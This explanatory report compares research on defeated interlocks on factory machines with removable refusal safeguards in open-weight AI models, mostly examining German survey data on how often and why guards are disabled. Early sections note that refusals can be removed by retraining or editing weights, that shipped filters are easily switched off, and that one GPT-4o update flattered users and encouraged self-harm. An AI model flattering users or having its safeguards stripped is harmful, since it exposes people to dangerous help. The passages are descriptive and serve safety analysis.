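# What research on defeated machine guards implies for removable safeguards in open-weight AI models

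## What are machine interlocks and removable model safeguards?

Machine guards are barriers that keep people away from machine parts that can cut, crush or trap them. Many guards can be opened so that workers can load the machine, clean it and clear jams, and opening one normally stops the machine. Workers often disable this automatic stop so that they can work with the guard open. Occupational-safety researchers have studied how often this happens, why, and what reduces it.

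Developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter a copy. They usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, but a person who has a copy can remove the refusals. Machine interlocks are similar in that the people they restrain can also reach them. Research on defeated machine guards might therefore help predict what people will do with AI models, or the similarity might be superficial.

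### Guards, interlocks and light curtains

Machine guards are meant to prevent severe injuries such as amputations. American private industry had 8,450 non-fatal amputation cases in 2005, according to *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations* (2007), a guide for small businesses from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. About 44% of all workplace amputations happened in manufacturing. The machines that cause them include presses, saws, conveyors and pairs of rollers that pull in a hand where they meet.

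The simplest protection is a fixed guard. Screws or nuts and bolts hold it in place, so removing it requires tools. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, puts fixed guards first in its order of protective measures, and the University of St Andrews' *Work Equipment (guidance)* recommends them wherever possible.

Fixed guards are often impractical because workers need to reach the parts behind them. Besides normal production, OSHA lists seven activities that expose people to amputation hazards: setting up, inspecting, clearing jams, adjusting, cleaning, lubricating and maintenance. Most of these bring somebody close to the working parts. If a machine jams every hour, a guard that takes ten minutes to unbolt is unsuitable. For parts that employees need to reach regularly, the St Andrews guidance recommends a movable guard with an interlock.

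An interlock is a device that stops a machine, or keeps it from starting, while a movable guard is open. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard on the subject, names the parts. On a lathe guarded by a sliding door, for example, the door carries a shaped metal tongue, called the actuator, and the machine's frame holds a position switch with a slot for the tongue. While the door is shut, the tongue holds the switch in one state, the switch signals that state to the control system, and the control system allows the spindle to turn.

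When someone opens the door, the tongue leaves the slot, the mechanism inside the switch moves, and the switch's output changes. In an electromechanical switch, this means a pair of contacts separates. The control system then sends a stop command, which brings the machine to a safe state, and blocks any new start while the door is open.

A heavy spindle takes time to stop, and a worker could reach it while it is still turning. Some interlocked guards therefore also have a lock that holds the door shut until the danger has passed, so the worker has to wait. Closing and locking the door again does not restart the machine, so the worker also has to give a start command. None of this takes long, but a worker who opens the door dozens of times in a shift has to repeat it each time.

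The weakness of an interlock is that it detects only the position of the actuator. If a spare tongue is in the slot, the control system receives the same signal as it would from a closed door, even if the door is open. ISO grades coded actuators, which fit only particular switches, by the number of different codes available, from fewer than ten at the lowest level to more than a thousand at the highest. More codes make it less likely that a spare from another machine will work.

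Some openings, such as those where loaded pallets leave a machine, cannot have a barrier. A factory can instead use a protective device that senses people. The best-known is the light curtain, which sends beams across the opening and, as the trade magazine ISHN explains, shuts off the machine when something interrupts them. *Hazards and risks*, from the South Australian regulator SafeWork SA, groups light curtains with pressure-sensitive mats and scanners, and reserves all these devices for places where a physical barrier is unsuitable.

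Once a person has stepped right through a light curtain, the beams are no longer interrupted, and the machine could start with that person inside, a problem that a door does not have. The machine therefore needs a reset button, which someone must press before it runs again. The British trade magazine SHP points out that a colleague at the outside panel may still press the button while somebody is in the cage, and it suggests adding other devices in such places, such as a laser scanner or a system of keys.

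### What counts as defeat

Defeating a safeguard means making it ineffective so that the machine runs without it. Researchers and standards committees differ on what counts as defeat, so any figure for how often it happens depends on the definition used.

The broader definition comes from a two-year project that Germany's statutory accident insurers started in September 2003. They had noticed that disabled safeguards kept turning up in investigations of serious accidents, but their accident statistics had no category for them. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (roughly, "Defeat of safeguards on machinery"; Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports the results. Under its working definition, a safeguard is defeated when someone makes it ineffective and, as a consequence, someone uses the machine in a way its designer did not intend or without the protection it needs. The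 definition covers any means of doing this and includes every manual intervention that the work requires, so a safeguard that a fitter disables only for setting up also counts as defeated.

The European standard then in force, EN 1088, was narrower. It required interlocks that nobody could bypass "in a simple way", which it explained as a deliberate act by hand or with a readily available object, such as a screw, needle, piece of sheet metal, key, coin or tool needed for the machine's ordinary use. A draft amendment of May 2005 added spare actuators and common tools such as screwdrivers and pliers. The 2024 ISO standard keeps the same approach, defining defeat as a "reasonably foreseeable action", by hand or with readily available objects, that puts an interlock out of action or bypasses it. Its list of objects adds adhesive tape, string and wire.

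The two definitions serve different purposes. Manufacturers need a standard to know what to design against, and they cannot design against everything a skilled and patient person might do. Researchers counting the machines that run without protection have no reason to leave such people out. If a maintenance engineer rewrites the control software so that it ignores the door switch, that is plainly defeat under the German definition but doubtful under the standard's, since specialist programming is probably not a readily available object.

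The definitions also differ in which safeguards they cover. ISO's applies only to interlocks, while the German one also includes fixed guards and light curtains. Apfeld and colleagues' best-known estimate, that about 37% of machine safeguards are defeated permanently or temporarily, covers all these types.

For a comparison with AI the German definition is the more useful of the two. Nobody undoes a model's training with a coin.

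### Open-weight models and their refusals

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. Training sets their values, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models. The finished weights are stored in files, so anyone who has those files has the result of that training.

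A developer can keep the files private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet, as Anthropic did with Claude 4. Or it can publish the files, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 and Meta did with Llama 4. People often call the published models "open source", but the term is usually wrong because most developers who release weights hold back the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences.

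Publishing a model's weights lets researchers examine the model directly, small companies adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and users keep sensitive data on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks.

The drawback is that nobody can take back an open-weight release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. A hosting site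 can delete its copy of a model, which will stop some casual users, but the copies on other people's disks remain.

In its first and longest stage of training, a model learns patterns from an enormous body of data, some of it dangerous. Later, in safety fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on additional data to make it safer. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The model then refuses a request for bomb-making instructions that it might otherwise have answered.

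Harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart because very different people can use the same words. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about the weak points of national plans against biological attack, which a civil servant could ask in order to fix the plans and an attacker could ask in order to exploit them. A model that answers everyone will help some attackers, but refusing everyone would also turn away the civil servant. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it is the closest equivalent in AI models to a locked door that keeps an honest machinist waiting.

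Refusal training also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse (2025)* distinguishes safeguards that block access to a harmful capability from those that keep the model from having it. Refusals block access, as does a machine guard, which covers the blade without removing it. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data is closer to building a machine without a blade.

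Many AI services also have safeguards outside the model. Separate programs scan what the user types and what the model produces, and block whatever looks harmful. The operator may also watch accounts for misuse and close some of them. These safeguards work well enough on a company's own servers, where the user cannot alter them. With an open-weight model, the user runs the whole system, so the developer can only supply a filter with the weights and hope the user switches it on. Casper and colleagues call such filters "trivial" to disable.

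Trained-in refusals are more firmly attached, since they are part of the weights and every copy includes them. But users also have the weights and can undo most of the refusals by retraining or editing them, which is what removal means for a model. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a survey that found thousands of online repositories of apparently altered models, Sokhansanj (2025) distinguishes removal from jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a cleverly worded prompt that gets a harmful answer out of a model whose safeguards are still in place. It takes some skill to write, and a company that runs the model can often patch the weakness. Removal permanently changes the model itself, and the person who does it can share the altered model with people who have no skill.

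*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove.

### Does one predict the other?

A machinist can reach the switch on the lathe door, just as a person who has downloaded a model has the files that contain its refusals. In both cases, the manufacturer wanted the safeguard to stay in place but isn't present when the product is used. A customer of a closed AI service has no such access to the model or its safeguards, much like someone who sends a drawing to a workshop and gets the finished part by post without going near the machine or its guard.

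Factory regulators warn that people may override guards that get in their way. HSE says safeguards that are inconvenient or easy to override may encourage workers to take risks, and it tells employers to find out why workers override them and address the reasons. OSHA cautions that employees may override a guarding method that interferes with the machine's operation. If the same holds for AI, many people who remove a model's refusals, or download a model without them, do so because the refusals interfered with harmless work. Developers could then reduce demand for removal by reducing over-refusal.

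That prediction is testable, but there is an obvious reason to doubt it. Machinists who defeat interlocks don't want to be injured, whereas some people who want a model without refusals want exactly the answers the refusals were meant to prevent. Making the safeguard more convenient would not remove that motive. How well the factory evidence applies to AI depends a good deal on how many such people there are.

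The comparison between defeated machine guards and removable model safeguards seems to be new. One web search and one search of research preprints found no earlier work that makes it, but two searches are weak evidence that none exists.

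## How often are machine guards defeated, and how is that known?

In a 2004 survey, German safety professionals and other factory staff estimated that about 37% of the safeguards on metalworking machines were defeated, either permanently or some of the time. In a second survey, conducted across all industries from 2020 to 2022, respondents estimated that about 27% of machines had a defeated safeguard. Both figures are averages of respondents' estimates, and nobody inspected a random sample of machines for either survey. Defeat is almost certainly common in German factories, but its exact rate is unknown.

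### Why the researchers asked instead of counting

The insurers' accident statistics had no category for defeated guards, so they could not show how often guards were defeated. Apfeld and colleagues, who ran the first survey, still tried to use them to narrow the number down. For 1996 to 2000, the statistics showed 676,690 non-fatal and 385 fatal accidents on machines. In about 60% of cases the machine was moving as intended and nothing had failed, slipped or tipped over. A smaller group of 277,633 accidents happened while someone was operating or controlling the machine, and in 62,080 of those the person reached in or came too close. Some of these people probably got in past a defeated guard, but the statistics don't show how many.

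The metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms, and the team thought that visiting every factory would paralyse the insurers for years. A random sample of a few hundred firms would have taken much less work, but inspectors would still have had to see the machines as they normally run, a problem the team also raised.

Finding defeated guards depends on the firm's cooperation, because most defeats are easy to hide. When inspectors examined about 200 defeated machines, the people who filled in the forms thought that 90% of the defeats could be quickly undone. A worker who hears that an inspector has arrived may only have to pull a spare actuator out of a switch and shut the guard door.

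Firms may also remove evidence that a guard was defeated after an accident. In *Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Safeguards on machines"), Apfeld recalls accident investigations in which dirty, corroded machines had brand-new position switches by the time the investigator arrived.

### The 2004 survey

The team therefore used two questionnaires. A short one collected opinions on how common it was for guards to be defeated, and a longer one recorded details of particular machines whose guards had been defeated.

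The team gave out the short questionnaire in the spring and summer of 2004, mostly at the insurers' training centres, and got 940 copies back. About 65% came from the insurers' inspectors or from company safety specialists. The rest came from other course participants, who worked in operations or management. Respondents estimated what percentage of machine safeguards were permanently defeated and what percentage were temporarily defeated. The average estimates were 14.1% and 22.7%, which add up to the well-known figure of about 37%.

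The company safety specialists' figures added up to 32%, and the inspectors' to 38%. It is hard to say which group to believe. The specialists see the same machines every week, but they are partly responsible for them and may prefer to think well of their own plant. Inspectors see many plants, but only on visits, when workers can hide a defeat.

Individual answers varied far more than these group averages. For permanent defeat, the standard deviation (how widely answers spread around their average) was 14.5 percentage points, about as large as the average itself. Since nobody can answer less than zero, many respondents must have given very low figures and a few very high ones. The standard error was only about half a point, but it measures how precisely the survey captured average opinion, not whether that opinion was right. More questionnaires would have reduced the standard error without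 making respondents any better informed about the machines. DGUV, the umbrella association of the German accident insurers, therefore overstates the survey's reliability when it writes that the 940 questionnaires "permitted a valid estimate".

The question's wording causes two more problems. Apfeld and colleagues say the question was about the respondent's own firm, but the printed version refers only to "safeguards on machines", so some people may have answered for their own plant and others for German industry as a whole. The question about temporary defeat also gave no time period, so a guard that a fitter bypasses for ten minutes a month could count the same as one that is out of action for half of every shift. If the answers are right, the share of safeguards out of action at any given moment must therefore be lower than 37%.

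Winfried Kumm, responsible for workplace safety at Audi's Neckarsulm plant, told the researchers that guards had presumably been defeated there too, but that the company could not confirm such enormous frequencies from its own experience. The safety officer at Meissner, which makes foundry tooling, described occasional defeats while workers were setting up enclosed milling machines. Reports from two firms cannot refute an average, and firms willing to be interviewed about defeat may take more care than most. But Kumm's doubt is reasonable, because the researchers had no count of defeats to set against it.

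### The 202 machines

The longer questionnaire is more reliable because each copy describes a real machine. Inspectors used it on routine visits whenever they found a defeated safeguard or an employee pointed one out, and 202 copies were returned. The results show what kinds of machine are affected, but not how common defeat is, because every machine in the sample had a defeated safeguard.

A quarter of the machines were machining centres, which mill and drill under computer control. Another 16% were computer-controlled lathes, and 13% were presses. About 71% of the questionnaires came from firms with fewer than 250 employees.

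Of the defeated machines whose age was known, 58% dated from 1995 or later. The EU's machinery directive, which requires manufacturers to build safeguards that are not easy to bypass, became binding at the start of 1995, as Apfeld noted in a 2011 talk, so people also defeat safeguards on machines built since the rules took effect. The sample cannot support Apfeld's later claim that people defeat safeguards above all on modern machines, because nobody recorded the age of the machines whose safeguards still worked. If 58% of all machines in these factories also dated from 1995 or later, new machines would be no more prone to defeat than old ones.

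The sample has other biases. As Apfeld and colleagues acknowledge, inspectors are more likely to notice a taped switch than a change to the control software. They are also more likely to come across defeats that last. In 69% of cases where someone had defeated a safeguard for a particular task, nobody restored it for automatic production, the machine's normal running. Yet respondents to the short questionnaire thought temporary defeat was more common than permanent defeat. The two results are compatible because an inspector who visits on one day of the year will probably see a defeat that lasts all year and miss one that lasts ten minutes.

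Only about 31% of the long questionnaires were completed on the spot. The inspectors or their contacts filled in the rest afterwards, so some of the detail depends on memory. The team assumed that the firms were typical because the questionnaires went to inspectors at random, but it couldn't check this because it had promised the firms anonymity and collected too little information about them.

### The survey of 2020 to 2022

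The insurers' research institute, IFA, repeated the study about 16 years later, this time for all industries. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports 839 people's answers to a 16-question online survey. Just under 70% of respondents were safety professionals, and 71% had more than ten years' experience.

The main question, which was better than its predecessor, asked what percentage of machines "in the companies you supervise" had defeated safeguards. Respondents answered from their own experience. On average, they estimated that safeguards were permanently defeated on 10% of machines and temporarily defeated on 17.2%, a total of 27.2%. Temporary defeat meant that workers defeated the safeguard for certain tasks and restored it afterwards. If the estimates are right, between 10% and 27% of machines are running without a safeguard they should have at any given moment.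 DGUV considers permanent defeat especially dangerous because it also threatens people who do not know about it.

The survey's weak point is its recruitment. IFA advertised it at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and on social media, so respondents selected themselves. Someone who has just found a bridged door switch has more reason to respond than someone who has never seen one. Some respondents had also probably read an estimate before they gave their own. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, an article written with the insurers, Hofmann (2022) tells readers that experts blame defeat for about a quarter of accidents on stationary machines before inviting them to take the survey. Both effects would tend to raise the figures, but by an unknown amount.

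The table gives the averages from both surveys.

| Respondents | What they estimated | Permanent | Temporary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, all | safeguards | 14.1% | 22.7% | 36.8% |
| 2004, insurers' inspectors | safeguards | 14.6% | 23.5% | 38.1% |
| 2004, company safety specialists | safeguards | 12.2% | 20.0% | 32.1% |
| 2020–22, all | machines | 10.0% | 17.2% | 27.2% |
| 2020–22, wood and metal working | machines | | | 39.6% |
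| 2020–22, energy, textiles, electrical and media products | machines | | | 23.6% |
| 2020–22, raw materials and chemicals | machines | | | 22.4% |
| 2020–22, firms with 1 to 49 employees | machines | | | 37.1% |
| 2020–22, firms with 250 or more employees | machines | | | 23.1% |

The rate in wood and metal working is well over one and a half times that in the other two sectors shown. DGUV draws no conclusions about the remaining sectors, which each had fewer than 100 respondents.

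Small firms also did much worse than large ones, probably in part because they pay less attention to defeat when they buy machines. Of respondents from small firms, 34% said that their company considered it then, against 65% from large firms. But only 14% of respondents, or about 117 people, worked in or for firms with fewer than 50 employees, and DGUV gives no breakdown by sector and size together. If many of those 117 people came from joineries and metal workshops, the difference between small and large firms may be partly due to sector.

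For a comparison with AI models, the rough size of these numbers matters more than their exact values. Even if the 2004 respondents overestimated defeat by a factor of three, more than one safeguard in ten would still have been out of action at least some of the time, in an industry where a worker who defeats a safeguard can lose a hand. But the 37% is the respondents' estimate, so it would be a mistake to compare it with a count of altered AI models as if both were measurements.

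### Has defeat become rarer?

The 37% total is a share of safeguards and the 27% total is a share of machines, so the surveys do not show that defeat became less common.

Suppose a workshop has ten machines with four safeguards each, and workers defeat one safeguard on each of four machines. Then 40% of the machines have a defeated safeguard, but only 10% of the safeguards are defeated. In most factories, the share of machines will be higher than the share of safeguards. So if the 27% figure literally refers to machines, the share of safeguards would be even lower, and the fall since 2004 would be larger than it looks.

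The samples also differ, which has the opposite effect. The first survey covered only metalworking, while the second covered every industry, including some where defeat seems to be rarer. The closest match in the second survey is wood and metal working, where the estimate is 39.6% of machines. That is slightly above the old figure, but it includes woodworking and counts machines rather than safeguards. Depending on how many safeguards a typical machine has, the share of safeguards defeated could have fallen a lot, a little or not at all.

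When IFA asked respondents about the trend, 57.3% thought that fewer machines were being defeated than ten years earlier, 18.5% thought more were, and 24.2% saw no change. This is the best evidence for a decline, but it relies on ten-year-old memories, and most respondents had spent those years trying to reduce the number. Stefan Otto of IFA did not claim a decline when he presented the results in December 2022, and he wrote that the frequency was still considerable.

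### How many accidents does defeat cause?

Of the 202 defeated machines in the first study, 27 had already had an accident and 13 a near miss, together about one machine in five. Apfeld and colleagues caution that defeat was not the only possible cause of these events. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody can calculate from it how much defeat adds to the risk. That would require knowing how many accidents happened on similar machines with working safeguards over the same number of years.

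In the later survey, 25.7% of respondents knew of an accident caused by defeat in their company or the companies they supervised, and 27.1% knew of a near miss. The question was whether this had ever happened, so the answers don't give a yearly rate. A consultant who looks after 20 firms also has more chances to know of a case than a safety officer who looks after one. DGUV reports that 36.8% of companies where superiors tolerated defeat had had such an accident, compared with 17.9% where they did not. But the same person gave both answers, and someone who investigates an accident is likely to learn what the supervisor knew.

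The most quoted figure is that defeated safeguards cause 10,000 accidents a year in Germany. It seems to come from another question on the short 2004 questionnaire, which asked what percentage of workplace accidents on machines was due to defeated safeguards. Respondents had no statistics to consult, and their answers averaged 24.8%, with a standard deviation almost as large.

In his 2011 talk, Apfeld showed this estimate, rounded to 25%, and on the next slide gave totals of 10,000 accidents and eight deaths for Germany in 2008. The slides contain no calculation. If he took a quarter of all machine accidents, he must have started from about 40,000. That is far below the insurers' own figures for 1996 to 2000, which come to at least 135,000 machine accidents a year, a quarter of which would be more than 30,000. Apfeld may have counted only accidents on stationary machines, which is how Hofmann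 words the claim.

DGUV has since been more careful. DGUV (2021), an information sheet, repeats that experts attribute a good quarter of machine accidents to defeated safeguards, but infers only that there are several thousand such accidents a year. *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, DGUV's web page for manufacturers and employers, also gives the number as "thousands".

EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, still gives the exact figure of 10,000 and credits it to the survey of 2020 to 2022. DGUV's report on that survey does not contain the figure, and none of the 16 questions could have produced it. It probably began as a guess by people filling in a form in 2004. The true number could well be in the thousands, but no one has counted these accidents either.

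### Figures from other countries

The evidence from outside Germany is thinner. Apfeld writes that other countries also have figures on defeat. Schmersal-Polska's *Manipulacja*, an article from the Polish branch of a maker of safety switches, mentions a 2008 survey by Suva, the Swiss accident insurer, and another by its Austrian counterpart AUVA. It says their conclusions were similar to the German ones but gives no rates, so the 37% can't be checked against them. The article also misreports the German result as a share of machines instead of safeguards, so its summary of the other two surveys may also be inaccurate.

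## Why do workers defeat guards?

Workers defeat guards mainly because a guard gets in the way of a particular task, and many machines offer no safe way to do that task. The guard can then stay defeated long after the task ends, because work usually continues without an accident and supervisors often tolerate the situation. Over-refusal in AI models resembles only the first cause, a safeguard that obstructs a task. If habit and tolerance also keep guards defeated, removing the obstruction will not bring all of them back into use.

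Most of the evidence comes from the German study of 202 defeated machines. It had no comparison group, so operators' answers show which reasons people give, but not how much each reason increases the likelihood of defeat.

### What workers gain

The questionnaire included an open question asking operators how the defeat helped them. About 23% said it made their work faster. The other common answer was a better view of the process, though Apfeld and colleagues give its share as 12% in one passage and about a quarter in two others. Roughly 8% named quicker fault clearance, another 8% easier movement, and 7% faster setup. In just over 9% of cases, operators said the work required the defeat.

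The 940 people who filled in the short questionnaire gave similar reasons. Saving time made up 22% of their answers, pressure of time or performance 14%, higher output 7%, and convenience about 15%. Ignorance or underestimation of the danger came up about half as often as saving time (179 times against 353). Most of these respondents were safety professionals, whom one might expect to blame carelessness first.

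Respondents to the longer questionnaire also rated how much the safeguard hindered their work, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). Obstruction of the view averaged 2.6, while limits on what the machine could do, slower work and interruptions each averaged about 2.0. Only the obstructed view scored above the scale's midpoint of 2.5, and only slightly, although Apfeld and colleagues describe these hindrances as medium to strong. The typical safeguard in the sample seems to have been a moderate nuisance, but the averages could hide a few machines on which the guard made a task impossible.

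A moderate nuisance may be enough to make workers defeat a guard, because doing so takes little effort. It took 12 minutes on average, and in about three quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool or key. Of 126 recorded methods, 73% involved the position switch on a guard. The most common was to unscrew the actuator from the door and leave it in the switch. Only 9% involved taking down a fixed guard, and 3% involved changing the software. If an open door saves 20 seconds each time, the worker recovers the 12 minutes after 36 openings, which on some machines takes less than a shift.

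A door needs only one actuator, but switch manufacturers told the researchers in confidence that they sell far more actuators than switches. Some of the extra actuators must replace worn or broken ones, but others may be used to defeat the switches.

### Machines with no safe way to do the job

On many of the 202 machines, workers had little choice but to defeat the safeguards. They did so on 100 machines in automatic mode, and 60 of those had no safe way to make the manual interventions that the work required. They did so on 82 machines in special modes, such as setting up or changing tools, and 63 of those also lacked a safe way to intervene. A machine can be in both groups, so the two counts cannot be added together.

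These shares are much larger than the 9% of operators who said that the work required defeat. The two results are compatible, because an operator whose machine lacks a suitable mode can often finish the job by stopping the machine, opening the door, looking, closing it and starting again. That operator would probably describe the benefit of defeat as "faster work" or "a better view". Some of the operators who named speed may therefore have defeated guards because their machines lacked a suitable mode.

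Apfeld and colleagues give a lower figure in their overview, saying that 30% to 40% of machines had no safe solution. They may have divided by all 202 machines, since 60 and 63 are each about 30% of that number. The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. If most machines with working guards also lacked a safe mode, a missing mode would not explain why workers defeated some guards and not others.

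The tasks that people name do support the explanation. In the short questionnaire, 45% of respondents named clearing faults on the machine as a time when safeguards are defeated, and 40% named setting up. In the survey of 2020 to 2022, 63.3% named troubleshooting and fault clearance, 52.1% setting up and adjustment, and 51.1% repair. DGUV notes that people doing such work need to see the machine move and to control the movement precisely. If the manufacturer has provided no adequate safe mode for this, workers have an incentive to defeat the safeguard.

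It is puzzling that workers defeat guards in automatic mode, because a machine that runs by itself should need few interventions. In *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006) show that only 143 of the 940 respondents to the short questionnaire named this mode, yet inspectors recorded it for about half of the 202 machines. Part of the explanation is probably that workers defeated many guards for one task and did not restore them. The longer questionnaire would have counted these guards too, because it asked for the modes "for which or in which" workers defeated safeguards.

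On 40 of the machines in automatic mode and 19 of those in special modes, workers defeated the guard even though they had a safe way to do the job. The 40 included 12 computer-controlled lathes and milling machines, and the safeguard slowed the work on seven of these. It restricted the view on five of the eight machining centres. Apfeld and colleagues doubt the complaints about the view, because coolant and flying chips hide the workpiece during machining even when the door is open. These numbers are only suggestive because each group contains so few machines.

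Apfeld and colleagues blame the missing modes partly on cost and partly on the standards for particular machines, which offered no practical way to do this work safely. They also suspect that manufacturers "walled up" their machines because they were unsure how to satisfy the EU's machinery directive, but they did not test this.

### One machining centre, from task to defeat

One of the study's two detailed cases is a computer-controlled machining centre, built in 2001, that meets its safety standard but is unsuitable for the work. A cabin with windowed guard doors on two sides encloses the working space. In automatic mode, the machine runs at full speed, but only with the doors shut. Setting-up mode allows work with a door open but limits the cutter to 50 revolutions per minute.

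The firm uses the machine to finish large, one-off moulds. Changes in temperature and humidity can leave a mould up to 0.05 mm off its intended size, and finishing reduces the error to 0.01 mm. Before finishing, the operator has to steer the cutter by hand to the zero point, from which the machine measures its later movements.

On these moulds, the zero point lies in a recess where the workpiece surrounds the cutter on several sides. The operator can't see the zero point well enough through the windows, so he or she has to open the door. But the high-speed cutter will break when it touches the metal unless it turns at 5,000 revolutions per minute or more, which is at least 100 times the speed that setting-up mode allows.

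The operator therefore needs the door open while the cutter runs fast, which neither mode permits. Someone got around this by leaving an actuator in the door switch, so the machine can now make every movement at full speed with the door open.

Apfeld and colleagues considered other solutions. Touch probes could find the zero point, but writing a separate program for every mould would cost too much for a job of about five hours, and the probes might not be accurate enough. A camera could get dirty and would not show depth. The standard for machining centres already provided for a third mode, in which the operator works with the door open, at reduced speed, while holding down a button. This machine would have needed a different control system for that mode, which the firm should have considered when ordering it.

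The operator needs the doors open only to find the zero point. The operator could then shut them for the rest of the job, but because an actuator is always in the switch, the machine can run with them open.

The second case, a computer-controlled lathe, has the same conflict. With the door open, the standards allowed 50 revolutions per minute. Smoothing a part with emery cloth takes more than 1,000, and scraping the sharp edge off a drilled hole takes more than 500. In both cases, the manufacturer had followed the standard, but the workers had a job that the standard did not provide for.

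### Why defeat stops feeling dangerous

The operators of the 202 machines did not think they were taking much of a risk. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the danger of defeating the guard at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. More than half of the inspectors and specialists called the danger high or very high, compared with 9% of the operators.

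Almost 90% of operators knew about the defeat, so ignorance of it cannot explain the gap. Only 3% saw defeating guards as a sporting challenge, and only 7% felt unsafe at the machine. Nearly a third regarded the safeguard as harassment and thought that the machine didn't need one. About 29% agreed that they were brave and accepted a higher risk of accident, which is hard to reconcile with the low ratings.

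Apfeld and colleagues explain the low ratings by what happens after a defeat. People repeat actions that bring rewards and drop those that bring penalties. A worker who defeats a guard finishes the job faster, and on most days nobody is hurt or complains. Working with the guard brings a small penalty every time, such as a wait or a poor view. After many days without injury or complaint, the worker goes from thinking "nothing has happened a thousand times" to thinking "nothing ever happens", and then stops weighing the risk at all, as people do with any routine action.

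The researchers call the absence of accidents and reprimands "negative reinforcement". In standard learning theory, that term means the removal of something unpleasant, whereas the absence of an accident is just the absence of a punishment. Correcting the term strengthens their account, because defeating a guard does remove the unpleasant wait at the door.

The account is plausible and consistent with the accident records. Only about one machine in five had a recorded accident or near miss, so most operators were right that nothing had happened on theirs. But they may have wrongly concluded that nothing would, since a machine can run for years without incident even if its operator has a small chance each year of losing a hand.

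But the ratings were taken only once, after the defeat. Operators who had always thought the danger small may have been more willing to defeat the guard, in which case their low estimate of the danger would be a cause of the defeat as well as a result. Apfeld and colleagues also treat the inspectors' rating as roughly the true one. Inspectors know more about machine accidents than operators do, but they investigate the worst of them, which could make any defeated guard look more dangerous to them than it is.

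Poor training may be one reason workers defeat guards. Only about 60% of operators had demonstrably received safety instruction, and 58% were unclear about the legal and disciplinary consequences of defeating a guard. Operators cleared interruptions to the work themselves in 94% of cases, but only 36% had training for it.

### What supervisors know

Management often knows that workers defeat guards. Nearly 60% of the examined firms tolerated it, and about 14% of operators said their firm or colleagues expected it of them. Respondents to the short questionnaire put the share of tolerant firms lower, at about a third, but they were estimating for firms in general, not only those with a known defeat.

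Firms have a reason to tolerate the defeat of guards, because 83% of operators thought that it benefited the company. Ten percent of operators reported strong pressure from coworkers to defeat guards. Apfeld and colleagues conclude that management actively expected defeat in about 7% of cases, after excluding those where coworkers pressed for it. This figure may be too low, since a worker can be under pressure from both management and coworkers.

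Employers sometimes defeat guards too. *Reducing Waste in Healthcare through Occupational Safety and Health Measures*, a study of manufacturing in Taiwan, reports that employers or workers in some firms dismantle or switch off protective devices to increase production.

A defeated guard can stay defeated for years if nobody intervenes. *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* describes a British case in which an experienced machinist reached into a milling machine with a stick to clear swarf, the metal shavings left by cutting. The machinist's hand slipped, and the rotating cutter almost severed a finger. HSE's inspector found that someone had dismantled and deliberately disabled the interlock switch on the sliding door at least two years earlier.

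The later German survey links supervisors' behaviour to how often safeguards are defeated. Of the respondents, 50.7% knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard, and only 16.9% answered with a clear no. In companies where superiors tolerated defeat, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had a defeated safeguard, against 22.9% elsewhere. The gap was proportionally much larger for permanent defeat (10.9% against 5.7%) than for temporary defeat (22.1% against 17.2%, calculated by subtraction).

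DGUV takes this as a sign of managers' "huge influence". Managers probably do have some influence. A supervisor who objects could get a guard put back after a job even if the job still required its defeat, which would fit the pattern. But the survey doesn't rule out other explanations. Supervisors are more likely to come across defeats where there are more of them, and permanent ones are the easiest to notice. A factory with many badly designed machines might have both more defeat and more sympathetic supervisors. The same person also gave both answers, as with the accident figures.

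Tolerating defeated guards also hides the original fault. If workers defeat a guard to clear jams quickly, nobody tells the purchasing department that the machine jams or that its guard is impractical, and the firm doesn't complain to the manufacturer. In nearly a third of the examined cases, firms had made no complaint despite design faults in the machine's safety equipment. In 52% of all cases, they had not considered operators' wishes when buying machines. The firm may then buy another machine with the same fault, giving workers the same reason to defeat its guard.

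### The manufacturer's part

In 19 of the 202 cases, the manufacturer's maintenance or installation staff had shown workers how to defeat the safeguard. In ten cases, the means to do so, such as a code or a key, came with the machine.

In the survey of 2020 to 2022, 21.3% of respondents knew of cases in which a manufacturer's employees had defeated safeguards while working at the respondent's company or one the respondent supervised. Only 31.1% could rule it out. It happened most often during installation, test runs and first commissioning. Several respondents also reported that fitters had explained how to defeat safeguards, or that machines had arrived with substitute actuators. The 21.3% is the share of respondents who had ever encountered the practice, while the first study's 10% is a share of defeated machines, so the two figures don't show that the practice has doubled.

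A fitter has the same difficulty as the operator, since testing a new machine involves watching it move. But DGUV warns that employees may take the fitter's behaviour as encouragement to do the same. Employees who have watched the manufacturer's own expert run the machine with the door open have little reason to believe the warning on the door.

### What British researchers found

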